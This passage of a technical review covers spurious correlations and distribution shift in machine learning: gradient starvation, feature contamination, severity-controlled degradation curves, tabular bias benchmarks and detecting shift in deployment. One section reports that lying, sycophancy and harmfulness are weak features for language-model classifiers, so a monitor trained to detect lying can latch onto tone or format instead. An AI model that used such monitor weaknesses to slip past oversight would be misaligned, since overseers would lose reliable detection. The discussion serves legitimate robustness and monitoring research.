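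| Training time t | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

At p = 0.9, halving the ratio of the cue's weight to the core weight from 0.26 to 0.13 takes a hundred times as much training. The model never unlearns the cue, whose weight keeps rising towards a limit of ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). The ratio falls only because the core weight grows without limit.

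The core weight is always larger than the cue weight here, so reversing the cue causes no errors by itself. When the ratio of cue weight to core weight is 0.26, the cue would have to reverse and also grow to nearly four times its training size to cause an error. In real data, some examples have a weak core feature, and a smaller reversed cue would be enough to misclassify them.

To isolate this effect in a neural network, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each digit image, one with the cue matching the label and one with it opposed. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they leave the max-margin classifier unchanged, but the network trained on the duplicated data was more vulnerable to changes in the cue than one trained on the balanced data. The result was similar with a larger network and coloured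 lines on CIFAR-10 photographs.

### What later work found about the two skews

Ordinary networks may be less affected by both skews than this theory suggests. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* reports tests on four clusters of points in a plane, which a straight line could separate by label. Standard training was robust until about 99% of the data came from the process that linked the cue to the label. Stretching the clusters to distort their geometry then lowered accuracy by less than 1%. But two-dimensional clusters contain few of the hard cases that make large datasets difficult to fit, so these tests are weak evidence about geometric skew.

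The same experiments show that whether a larger network is safer or riskier depends on the core feature. Larger networks relied less on the cue when the core feature sufficed but had a complicated boundary. They relied more on the cue when the clusters overlapped, so that the core feature could not classify every example correctly, especially if the training data contained few counterexamples.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects which features a model relies on. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that models trained at high learning rates rely less on simple spurious features, across several datasets and architectures. The proposed explanation is that a network often begins by relying on the spurious feature, and large steps quickly make its predictions confident. The network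 is then confidently wrong on examples where the feature points to the wrong label, and those examples come to dominate the loss.

Suppose a two-class network relies only on the cue, and 2.5% of the examples contradict the cue. If the network's predictions have log-odds of 1, these counterexamples contribute about 10% of the total log loss. If the log-odds are 5, they contribute about 95%. In the experiments, the highest share that the counterexamples reached during training correlated very strongly with accuracy on balanced test data.

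The exact solution above cannot show this effect because it assumes infinitely small steps and its model never misclassifies a counterexample once training has begun. The slow correction it predicts therefore applies to a model that already classifies the counterexamples correctly. A network that still misclassifies them may correct itself much faster.

### Simple features and gradient starvation

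An older explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple features before complicated ones. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, this explanation usually assumes that the cue and the core feature both predict the training label perfectly but that the cue is easier to learn, for example because its relation to the label is closer to linear. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* provides some support for this explanation by showing that a network of fixed size relied more on the cue as the experimenters made the core feature's boundary more complicated.

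Gradient starvation is one way a network can come to rely on a spurious cue instead of the core feature. Once the network classifies an example confidently, that example contributes little to the gradient. If the network reaches this point by using the cue, little gradient is left for learning the core feature.

Suppose both features always agree with the label but the cue is three times as large. Gradient descent from zero raises each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so the cue gets three times the weight. Because the cue is also three times as large, it contributes nine times as much to the score. If training stops at a score of 5, the cue supplies 4.5 and the core feature 0.5. Without the cue, the core feature would have had to supply all 5. (Inside a real network, the core feature often remains readable even when the output ignores it, which is what last-layer retraining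 exploits.)

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, find that models withstand shifts in simple features better than in complex ones. In their theory, the target is the sum of a function of a simple feature, a function of a complex feature, and noise, and only the distribution of the features shifts. A model can usually estimate the simple function more accurately from the same amount of data, so a shift in the simple feature magnifies a smaller error.

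The standard bound on test error multiplies the whole training error by ν, the largest factor by which any combination of the two features becomes more common in the test data. Simchowitz and colleagues multiply only the error in the simple part by ν, multiply the rest by the factor for the complex feature alone, and double the sum. If these factors are 10 and 2, and the simple part contributes 0.01 of a total training error of 0.10, the standard bound is 10 × 0.10 = 1.0, while theirs is 2 × (10 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.56.

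In these experiments, one feature counts as simpler than another if a model makes fewer errors on an equivalent task involving it when there is no shift. On photographs of faces, for example, baldness was simpler than big lips. When the task was to detect whether a face had either attribute, or exactly one of them, changing the frequency of baldness hurt performance less than changing the frequency of big lips. The same pattern appeared in synthetic regression and in a simulated robot arm, where the simple feature was the mass of an object and the complex one was the damping of the arm's joints. In Waterbirds, changing the mix of backgrounds reduced accuracy less than changing the mix of bird types. But bird type is the label in Waterbirds, so this compares a shift in the background cue with a shift in class balance, and it does not show that a model is robust to misleading backgrounds.

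The two findings are compatible because they assume different training data. The bound is finite only if every combination of features in the test also occurs in training, so the training data must include counterexamples. A model trained on enough of them can quickly learn that a simple cue contributes little or nothing. If there are none, the model tends to rely on the simplest feature, because no training example contradicts it. The two skews matter when counterexamples exist but are few.

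### Feature strength

A study published in August 2026 suggests that, at least for language models, we can often predict which of two features a model will learn when the training data contain no counterexamples. Its author trained classifiers to separate Spanish code from English prose, so that language and content predicted the label equally well. The author then tested the classifiers on Spanish prose and English code, and they classified the text by language.

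The author repeated this with 37 two-valued text features, such as capital letters, emotional tone and lying. They form 663 usable pairs, and each pair can line up in two ways, which makes 1,326 contests. All the main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. In one version the author fine-tuned the whole model to give the label, and in another trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and leaves the model unchanged.

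The author then gave each feature a single strength score, fitted separately for each training method. The difference between two scores predicts how strongly the classifier will favor one feature over the other, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts a result. Strength is measured in nats, the units of natural log-odds, so a difference of 5 nats means odds of about 150 to 1. To test the scores, the author left out one pair at a time, refitted the scores, and predicted which feature the classifier would favor in that pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

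For probes, strength is mostly a matter of how far a feature moves the average activations. Write a and b for the shifts in activation that the two features cause. The two training classes differ by a + b, and a regularised probe reads roughly along that direction. In a swapped passage the features pull in opposite directions, and the margin between them is proportional to

(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

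A model relies more on the feature with the larger shift, and a feature's influence grows with the square of its shift. The same squaring appeared in the gradient starvation example, where a cue three times as large had nine times the influence. Fine-tuning follows this rule less closely. For instance, short planted strings influenced fine-tuned models much more than their average activations would suggest.

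The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A monitor trained on examples of lying that also share a tone or format may therefore learn the tone or format instead. Exaggerating the weak feature, for instance by making every sentence an outrageous lie, shifted fine-tuned models by about 3.7 nats on average, which could change the feature a model relied on only if the two competing features were close in strength. Exaggeration had little effect on the probes. In a model with 27 billion parameters, these weak features were stronger under fine-tuning, but only harmfulness increased much.

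Naming the wanted feature in the prompt was more effective. Adding an instruction to classify by that feature and ignore everything else moved the fine-tuned model towards it in the large majority of cases, and in the larger model this worked even for lying. The model relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named, probably because they had little left to gain. The instruction barely affected probes that averaged over the passage, so it changed the model's answer without much changing how the model represented the text.

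Counterexamples also helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data. This fits poorly with the simplest form of statistical skew, in which only the share matters. Adding all examples of one swapped combination to the training data led the classifier to get the remaining combination right as well in 69% of cases. This generalisation failed systematically once the strength gap exceeded about 12.7 nats, mostly for behaviours such as lying.

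The ranking of features was similar in other language models, especially for probes, but the method has limits. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs gave nearly every passage the same label. For a few pairs, reversing which values went together changed which feature the model relied on. The ratings also worked less well when six features competed at once.

The author rates the work's rigour slightly below that of an interim report from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. The greatest worry is the process that generated the passages. I would therefore trust the broad ranking more than any exact threshold.

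### Feature contamination

All of these accounts begin with a feature that predicts the label in training. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that networks also learn features uncorrelated with the label, and that this can make the networks fail under shift.

Zhang and colleagues model each input as a sum of core features, whose sign depends on the label, and background features, whose values are positive in training regardless of the label. The core features are enough for perfect classification. In the test, the background values become negative. The researchers prove that a two-layer ReLU network can do well on the training distribution and still fail this test, while a linear network does not learn the background features.

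A ReLU network can retain more of the background than a linear model because of how the updates combine. In a linear model, examples labelled +1 push the weights towards core + background and examples labelled −1 push them towards core − background, so on average the background cancels. But a ReLU unit that responds mainly to one class gets few updates from the other, so much of the background remains in its weights.

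Suppose such a unit adds one core feature to one background feature, each with the value 0.5. Its input is 1, and it fires. If the background feature changes to −0.5, the input is 0 and the unit doesn't fire, although the core feature has not changed.

Zhang and colleagues also trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of large pretrained image models such as CLIP, which perform well under distribution shift. The copies performed about as well as the originals on familiar data but much worse on shifted data. On the ImageNet-based tests, the copies closed only about half of the average robustness gap between standard and pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the difference between copies and originals, because any such correlations in the original representations should harm both alike.

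That argument has a gap, because a copy learns from a limited set of images and can pick up new spurious correlations while learning to reproduce the representation. If a component of the original responds to hooves, and most hooves in the training images stand on grass, the copy may compute that component partly from grass. The theorem's support for the claim that contamination can occur is therefore stronger than the copying experiment's support for the claim that contamination explains most real failures.

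An experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell the two accounts apart. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs independently of the label, nearly all of them bluish and about 20 greenish, then tested a network on greenish images only. Accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They attribute the drop to a hidden spurious correlation, although it looks like contamination. The difference between the blue and green channels contains a copy of the picture, and this copy changes sign when the tint changes. It therefore predicts the label in bluish images but points to the wrong label in greenish ones. Accuracy fell less when 10% of the training images were greenish, but this is consistent with both accounts, because a more varied background should reduce contamination too.

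A better test would balance the training data so that each background occurs equally often with each label, and then apply two different shifts. The first would change how often each familiar background appears with each label. Neither account predicts much loss here, because the network was trained on every combination. The second would use background values outside the training range. If accuracy still falls under this shift, and no function of the background predicted the label in training, the cause cannot be a spurious correlation with the label. It could be contamination, in which case a linear model trained on the same features should lose much less accuracy.

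Nagarajan and colleagues came close to running this test with their balanced CIFAR-10 data. Neither skew was present, but the network was still not fully robust when they changed the strength of the coloured lines. They suspected a cause specific to how neural networks learn, which could plausibly be contamination.

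## Measuring degradation when the severity is controlled

To measure how quickly a model's accuracy falls as conditions worsen, researchers make a shift more severe in known steps and test the same model at each step. They need to test this directly because knowing which features a model relies on is not enough to predict how quickly its accuracy will fall. The method works only for shifts that researchers can produce themselves, by editing images, resampling a dataset or generating new data.

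### Building a degradation curve

The experimenter chooses one type of shift, such as added noise, and builds a series of test sets that differ only in its severity. Ideally, every test set starts from the same examples, so that the more severe levels don't also contain harder pictures. The model stays fixed, because retraining or adapting it between levels would change the model as well as the severity. The experimenter then plots the score at every level and repeats the procedure with models trained from different random seeds.

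Testing at a single level of shift doesn't show how accuracy changes as the shift grows. Suppose a model scores 98% on familiar data and 38% at level 10. It may have lost 6 points at every level, or stayed at 98% up to level 8 and then dropped sharply. At level 5 it would score 68% in the first case and 98% in the second. Li and colleagues start from this problem, pointing out that most benchmarks cover many kinds of shift but only one degree of each, and that an average over several degrees also hides the difference.

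The levels on one curve share a model and usually the same pictures, so they are not independent observations. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) therefore resamples whole five-level series to estimate uncertainty. The levels must also belong to one kind of shift. When *Severe but Harmless* (2026) compared different kinds of shift by statistical distance, two fixed forecasting models performed better under the shifts that measured as most severe.

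### Varying the strength of a cue at test time

Changing how often a cue matches the label can also change how common each label is. Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, avoid this by keeping both labels and both values of the cue equally common in every training and test set. They describe the link between the label Y and the cue Z by the ratio

α = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 | Z = 0).

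With this balance, the cue matches the label in five out of six examples when α is 5, in half when α is 1, and in one out of six when α is 0.2. Sheng and colleagues trained language models on five text datasets with α at 5 or 0.2, then tested each model at values of α evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They repeated this with five seeds.

They summarise each curve by the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.5 for guessing when the labels are balanced. One of their methods, trained at α = 0.2, had a slope of 0.271 on online comments, so its score changed by about 0.27 for each tenfold change in α. Its slope on product reviews was only 0.020.

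A method can have a small slope because its score is low to begin with. Another method had a slope of 0.010 on clinical notes, but its average score was 0.526, so it had almost no room to fall. Sheng and colleagues also report the average score over the whole range of α to catch such cases.

Neither summary shows whether the loss accelerated. The rule for mixtures of environments partly answers this for plain accuracy. If the examples within each group stay the same, accuracy changes linearly with the share of examples in which the cue matches the label. Plotted against the logarithm of α, the same line becomes a shallow S, solely because the axis has changed. The curve is steepest at α = 1 and has only 56% of that steepness at α = 5 or 0.2.

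### Digits with increasing noise

The 2023 study by Li and colleagues shows that accuracy can start to fall sharply when noise gradually corrupts the image itself. They trained networks on digits at levels 0 (clean) and 1 of a ten-step noise scale, using ERM and more than 20 methods designed to improve performance on unfamiliar data, and tested them up to level 10. For each of the main methods, they selected the three networks out of 20 that did best at level 4 and tracked their accuracy at levels 5 and 6.

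| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ERM | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| ResNet-50, ERM | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

The small ERM networks, with about 370,000 parameters each, lost 30 points of accuracy between levels 4 and 5. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, they had lost at most 22 points over the four earlier steps combined, so the loss accelerated. It then slowed to 21 points between levels 5 and 6. Guessing would score about 10%.

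ResNet-50, a much larger network with about 25 million parameters, started to fail later. With ERM, it lost at most 3 points up to level 4, then 13 at level 5 and 29 at level 6. The decline was still accelerating at level 6.

Some of the fall after level 4 may come from selection, because networks chosen for their scores at one level tend to look better there than elsewhere. Selection is a less likely explanation for the gap between the last two rows, since Li and colleagues chose both sets of networks in the same way. Spectral decoupling, a method developed to counter gradient starvation, matched ERM at level 4 but was 22 points ahead by level 6. The accuracy of the three ERM networks also became less consistent. Its standard deviation rose from 0.3 points at level 4 to 14.6 at level 6, so detecting the spread required testing several networks beyond level 4.

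Li and colleagues made CIFAR-10 photographs darker and grainier to imitate poor light. Again, the models that did best under mild shifts were often significantly worse than others under strong ones.

Li and colleagues attribute the sudden fall in accuracy to ERM networks' reliance on local details, which break down once the noise reaches a certain level. Their heat maps for a network trained with CAD, the method that did best at the highest noise level, highlight the digit's overall structure, which could explain why that network fails only at a higher noise level.

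However, accuracy can fall suddenly without any feature breaking suddenly. In the single-cue Gaussian example, the cue weakens at a constant rate and accuracy still falls faster and faster. The ERM results for ResNet-50 fit that account quite well. On the probit scale, where the Gaussian example gives a straight line, the two drops are nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.87. But three levels are too few to decide between the explanations. A more direct test would measure how well the local details alone predict the digit at each noise level.

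### Training on the severe end

Li and colleagues tested whether robustness to a strong shift guarantees robustness to milder ones, which would let an engineer train only for the worst case. They trained ERM networks on clean images together with images from one shifted level, and averaged the results over 20 networks.

With noise, the shortcut worked. Networks that were more robust to strong noise were generally more robust to mild noise too.

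Training on both upright and strongly rotated digits improved accuracy at the strong rotation, but it could reduce accuracy at the mildest rotations compared with training on upright digits alone. With the low-light photographs, the effect depended on which level was added to the training data. Adding level 5 protected performance at the milder levels, while adding level 10 made it significantly worse and also lowered accuracy on clean pictures.

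One possible reason is that features that survive heavy noise also survive light noise, whereas a digit turned by 80 degrees may share few local features with one turned by 20. Whatever the cause, a model that scores well at the severe end still needs testing in the middle of the range, and it may also need training data from there.

### A pretrained model that fails early

Not every noise curve starts slowly. Li and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of images and captions. They left CLIP unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its features, using clean digits. On clean test digits, CLIP did as well as a network trained from scratch, but at the first noise level its ResNet-50 version fell more than 40 points behind.

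This leaves at most about 50 points to lose over the other nine levels before accuracy falls to that of guessing. Accuracy therefore dropped fastest at or near the beginning, the reverse of the early part of the curves above. The model's high initial accuracy did not give it a safe margin, even under mild noise.

Li and colleagues suspect the cause is that this kind of noise is rare in CLIP's training data. The results for rotation, which is more common, offer some support. Under mild to moderate rotation, the pretrained models were only slightly worse than networks trained from scratch, and under strong rotation they were much better. Adding slightly noisy digits to the linear classifier's training data also made some pretrained models much more robust.

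Pretraining on more data did not always help. On photographs of 15 kinds of birds, models pretrained on ImageNet handled noise and low resolution better than CLIP did. The gap was small under mild shifts and widened as the shift grew. The general lesson is to test pretrained models at the mildest levels too. The results don't show that pretraining makes models fragile, since they concern 2021 models with a simple classifier on top.

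### Generated images and the robustness slope

Noise and rotation are easy to apply in graded amounts but look artificial. *Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) uses an image generator to produce more realistic shifts. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and a small change in the code makes a small change in the picture. The experimenter can therefore control the size of the shift by choosing one region of codes for training and another for testing.

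They built three kinds of shift, each in one version resembling CIFAR-10 and another resembling ten classes of ImageNet. In the first, the test region grows beyond the training region. In the second, a region of constant size moves away from its original position. In the third, the codes spread further from the centre than they did in training. Friedman and Chowers define the intensity of a shift as

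1 − (size of the overlap between the two regions) / (size of the test region).

For example, if the training region is half of a sphere and the test region is the same half turned by 45 degrees, a quarter of the test region lies outside the training region, so the intensity is 0.25.

The overlap is usually impossible to calculate for a finite set of images, so Friedman and Chowers also measure the average distance from each test image to the nearest training image. They plot the change in accuracy against this distance and call the slope of the fitted line the robustness slope. A slope of zero means the model is fully robust to the shift, and a steep negative slope means its accuracy falls quickly.

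The loss was mostly linear in this distance, so degradation did not accelerate. This is compatible with the noise results, because the two studies use different shifts and scales. The generated pictures look much the same to a person at every level, while the heaviest noise nearly hides the digit. A loss that is linear in distance also need not be linear in the angle that the experimenter sets.

The slope makes it easy to compare training methods. Augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, raised accuracy and flattened the slope for every model that Friedman and Chowers tested with it, but accuracy still dropped by around 10% under shift. Doubling the number of training images from the same region made almost no difference. Training on images from the whole space of codes eliminated the loss, as expected, because the test images then fell within the training distribution.

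Convolutional networks were more robust than the other architectures, which included a vision transformer. But the training sets were no larger than CIFAR-10, and transformers usually need more data than that, so this ranking may not hold for large pretrained models.

An average curve can have a different shape from the individual curves it combines. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026) examines detectors of radio-signal problems such as spoofing. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. At four levels of increasing shift, the average loss of AUC was 0.002, 0.010, 0.019 and 0.064. The average loss accelerated, and most of it occurred in the last step.

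Detectors behaved very differently, even when they started with similar AUC. Those that used only a narrow set of measurements were fragile, while those that combined all five kept much more of their performance. Of the 52 combinations of detector and signal problem, 10 showed no upward trend in loss. An average like this can steepen because every detector gets worse faster, or because a few collapse at the last level.

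### Strength and extent of a corruption

In the impulse-noise experiment from *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, the loss of accuracy accelerated when the noise covered a large region of the picture and stayed almost flat when it covered a small one.

The theory behind this experiment distinguishes dense shifts, which can change every pixel, from sparse ones, which change only some. For a dense shift, such as a new camera angle, it guarantees that the class is recoverable only if the shifting factor goes no further beyond its training range than

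D / (2J).

D is the smallest gap, at the edge of the training range, between pictures of the true class and pictures of any other class. J is the fastest rate at which a picture can change as the factor changes. If the factor goes at most D/(2J) beyond its training range, a picture moves by at most D/2, so it does not cross the midpoint of the gap. For example, if D is 10 and J is 2, the factor can go 2.5 units beyond its training range.

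A sparse shift has no such limit if the unchanged pixels still identify the class and some technical conditions hold. A smudge on the top stroke of a 7 that makes it look like a 1 would violate the first condition.

Both results concern what a suitable method could recover in principle, and they do not guarantee that an ERM network will recover it. In this theory, a change of background is a sparse shift, which the paper illustrates with a cow on the moon. But a classifier that has learned to recognise cows by grass will fail on that picture even though every pixel of the cow is intact. A patch of noise may leave most of the useful features alone, whereas a new background can remove the cue that the model uses. The area of a corruption is therefore a poor measure of how much it will reduce accuracy, unless one also knows which parts of the image the model relies on.

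The paper's synthetic experiment adds little support for the contrast. As the distance grew, the proposed method scored 78, 69, 72 and 72% under dense shifts and 72, 72, 76 and 70% under sparse ones. Each figure comes from 50 runs with one test example per run, so its standard error is about 6 points. Neither series shows a clear trend, although the method beat its competitors in both.

### Making the cue stronger in training

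Most of the experiments above fix the model and make the test conditions worse to measure how a given model degrades. Others strengthen the cue in the training data and train a new model at each level to measure how much a stronger training correlation makes models rely on the cue. The two are easy to confuse because both "increase the spurious correlation" in some sense.

The two curves can have opposite shapes even when they end at the same point. In the single-cue Gaussian example, suppose we vary the strength of the cue in training from 0 to 1 and always test with the cue fully reversed. The best weight for the cue is proportional to its strength in training, so the models' accuracies are as follows:

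| Cue strength in training | Test like the training data | Test with the cue fully reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 86.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 92.1% | 24.0% |
| 0.75 | 96.4% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 9.0% |

Accuracy falls by 34 points at the first step and by only 4 at the last. When we instead fixed the model and weakened the cue at test time, accuracy fell slowly at first, then faster, before levelling off. We can therefore infer little about the shape of one curve from the other kind of experiment.

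The middle column also shows why this problem is hard to notice. As the cue gets stronger, accuracy on data like the training data improves while accuracy under the reversed cue falls sharply. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, found a similar divergence in detectors of buses and trucks. They cropped pictures of both vehicles from driving scenes, linked the colour white to trucks with a strength of 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 or 0.90, and trained a model at each setting.

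As the link rose from 0.75 to 0.90, accuracy for trucks increased by 4.2% on test sets with the same colour bias as the training data. On the original test data, the average precision for trucks, a standard score for object detection, fell by 21%. The model apparently relied more on colour. The original data are "unbiased" only in that nobody altered their colours; most buses and trucks in these scenes are white anyway. The two end points show that the loss grew, but not whether it accelerated.

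### Weak and strong cues in language-model training

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment with three Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the fine-tuning examples and tested the models on a wider range of questions. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, with DPO and KTO, which train it to prefer good answers to bad ones.

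The nine patterns included irrelevant dates in the correct answers, arithmetic problems whose answers were all between 1 and 5, and document questions whose preferred response was always "no answer". Training three models on each pattern, with three methods and at two levels, produced 162 trained models. The table shows accuracy for four of the patterns, averaged over the three models.

| Pattern in the training data | Method | 10% | 90% |
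|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no answer" | Supervised | 46.5% | 10.8% |
| Always "no answer" | DPO | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Answers found late in the document | Supervised | 43.9% | 32.0% |
| Irrelevant date in the answer | Supervised | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Arithmetic answers from 1 to 5 | Supervised | 53.8% | 64.3% |
| Arithmetic answers from 1 to 5 | KTO | 80.0% | 75.1% |

More contamination usually did little harm. Of the 27 combinations of pattern and method, only four lost more than 5 points on average, and one gained more than 10. However, two of the nine patterns are uninformative because most models scored close to zero on those tasks at both levels. Each combination of settings also had only one trained model, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

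The first row shows a large loss because a model that learns to reply "no answer" will get most answerable questions wrong. The gain in arithmetic is more surprising. In the published example, the experimenters added a final division to an ordinary word problem to bring the answer into the range. The worked solution still contained correct arithmetic with larger numbers, which may be why models still learned to solve other problems despite the restriction.

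Two levels are too few to show whether these losses accelerated, were steady or levelled off. Shuieh and colleagues do show that the share of contaminated examples is a poor guide to harm by itself, because the kind of pattern and the training method mattered at least as much.

### Biased samples of tabular data

*INCONVENIENT*, the October 2026 benchmark, applies the same idea to 200 tabular datasets. The test data always represent the original population, and only the training sample changes. The benchmark sets aside half of each dataset for testing and fits a linear model to the other half. It then ranks the training rows by how strongly each would push a chosen feature's coefficient in a chosen direction. An algorithm starts the sample with the highest-ranked rows and adds more until a model fitted to the sample meets the target. The target is a coefficient amplified by a factor of 1.15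 to 5, weakened to 0.2 to 0.9 times its original size, or reversed in sign.

This produced about 15,500 biased training sets. Compared with training on representative data, training on the biased sets lowered the tested methods' AUC by 0.18 to 0.24 on average in classification. In regression, it lowered R², the share of variance a model explains, by 0.35 to 0.45.

The designers removed every training set that reduced performance by less than 0.1, along with sets that were manipulated more strongly than an existing set but caused no more damage. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to be difficult, but it means these averages measure the size of substantial losses, not how often biased samples cause them.

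With such a filter, the average loss can understate how much safer larger samples are. This happened in the detailed results for CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, on two-class problems where the sample weakened the most important features. As the smallest permitted sample grew from 10% to 90% of the training rows, the average loss fell only from 0.18 to 0.11, but the number of sets in the average fell from 80 to 4. Some of the missing sets may have been impossible to construct, and others will have done too little harm to be included.

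To check their severity controls, the designers used 27 datasets that allowed every setting. Two of the three controls worked as intended:

- **Sample size.** Degradation was greatest when the algorithm could stop at 10% of the training rows, and it decreased for every method as the minimum rose. At 10% it was 0.09 to 0.23 in regression and 0.08 to 0.12 in classification. A smaller sample also gives a model less to learn from, so a comparison with random samples of the same size would be necessary to isolate the effect of the bias.
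- **Importance of the feature.** Distorting one of the features most correlated with the target cost 0.18 to 0.29 in regression and 0.07 to 0.11 in classification. For the least correlated features, the cost was below 0.07 and 0.04.

Both trends were consistent in direction, but this does not show that the loss accelerated. The importance control only ranks the features, so the bend of a curve drawn through its groups depends on how far apart the groups are placed.

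The third control, the size of the change to the coefficient, was unreliable. Amplification had inconsistent effects, and in regression, weakening a coefficient further did not always do more damage. The designers attribute this to side effects on other features, which were large. In classification, the remaining coefficients typically changed by slightly more than 100% of their original size. In regression, the typical change was 26% for amplification, 61% for weakening and 55% for reversal.

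This explanation fits amplification well, because amplification had a more regular effect in regression, where the side effects were smallest. It fits weakening less well, because weakening had a more regular effect in classification despite the larger side effects there.

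## Judging shifts that arise in real use

In real use nobody sets the severity of a shift, so engineers have to estimate it from incoming data. Labels usually come late or not at all, so engineers have only the inputs and the model's outputs to work with. Either can be a poor guide to how much accuracy the model has lost.

### Distances between old and new data

Kang and colleagues used a simple way to measure a shift, which is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. On held-out examples, an AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't separate the two, and an AUC near 1 means almost every new input is recognisable as new.

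Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead uses a similarity score k for pairs of inputs. Its square is

average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new),

which is zero if old and new inputs resemble each other as closely as they resemble their own kind. The Wasserstein distance is the least average movement from old inputs to new, as in Chen and Xia's optimal-transport measure.

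None of these measures depends on which features the model uses. The model in the single-cue Gaussian example computes the score c + 4s, so it would give no weight to an added third input such as brightness. If brightness rose by 5 in every example, the Wasserstein distance would be 5 and accuracy would stay at 98.7%. If the cue reversed instead, the distance would be at most 2, because the reversal moves each example by 2, but accuracy would fall to 9.0%.

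A monitor could miss the reversal. If the labels are equally common, the cue and the core feature each keep the same distribution after the cue reverses, and only the relation between them changes. A test that examines each input feature separately will detect no change, and a linear classifier trained to tell old data from new will have an AUC of 0.5.

### Two distant hospitals

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found that medical images could differ greatly from familiar data without a loss of accuracy. They studied PathGen-CLIP, which decides whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour by comparing the image with two short text descriptions. They kept the model fixed and applied it to images from five hospitals. Three of the hospitals, which shared a type of scanner, provided the reference for familiar data.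 The model had not trained on images from any of the five, but a hospital would often have to choose a reference in this way because the makers of commercial models rarely release their training data.

The other two hospitals each used a different scanner. Guan and Zhou divided each distance by the typical distance between a random batch of reference images and the whole reference set. MMD and Wasserstein distance were both about 25 times this baseline at each of the two hospitals, but the model's AUC for detecting tumours fell by about 0.25 at one and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. The Mahalanobis distance, which scales differences by the spread of the data, was about twice as large at the hospital where AUC rose as at the one where it fell.

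The pattern held in all 20 batches from each hospital, but the batches came from only two hospitals. The study therefore shows that a large distance can be harmless, but it does not show how often. A distance measure is still useful for prompting someone to check the model.

### Text from other years

For language models, the number of years between training and use is a natural scale of severity. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year's text from three large web collections. For a model trained on year s and tested on year t, they calculated the excess loss

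ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L is the test loss. Subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test year itself removes differences in how hard each year's text is to predict.

In all three collections, excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between training and test years. It was larger when models were trained on earlier text and tested on later text than the reverse, plausibly because later text still discusses earlier events, while earlier text can't mention later ones. A deployed model is always used on text written after its training data, so a test that mixes the two directions will understate its loss.

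Part of the drift comes from the way the text was collected. The mix of topics changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage. These results do not show that spurious features caused the loss, since a model trained on text from 2015 also lacks facts from 2020.

Accuracy does not fall over time on every task. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on later items in a test of matching citations to papers, but better on later items in a test of news questions. On both tests, older scores predicted future performance less accurately. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, Thomas and colleagues found that predicting each year's score from the previous year's alone gave an average error about a third lower than using the average of all past years. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the error in predicting the next month's score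 more than doubled as the evaluation used for the prediction aged from 1 month to 12.

### Prompts from other users and regions

Users also change what they ask. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and compared pairs of fine-tuned copies. In each pair, one copy had trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts, and the other on prompts from an earlier period, a different group of users or a different region. GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

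The table shows how the copy trained on shifted prompts performed. Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 out of 1 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity between two sets of text.

| Prompts differ by | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
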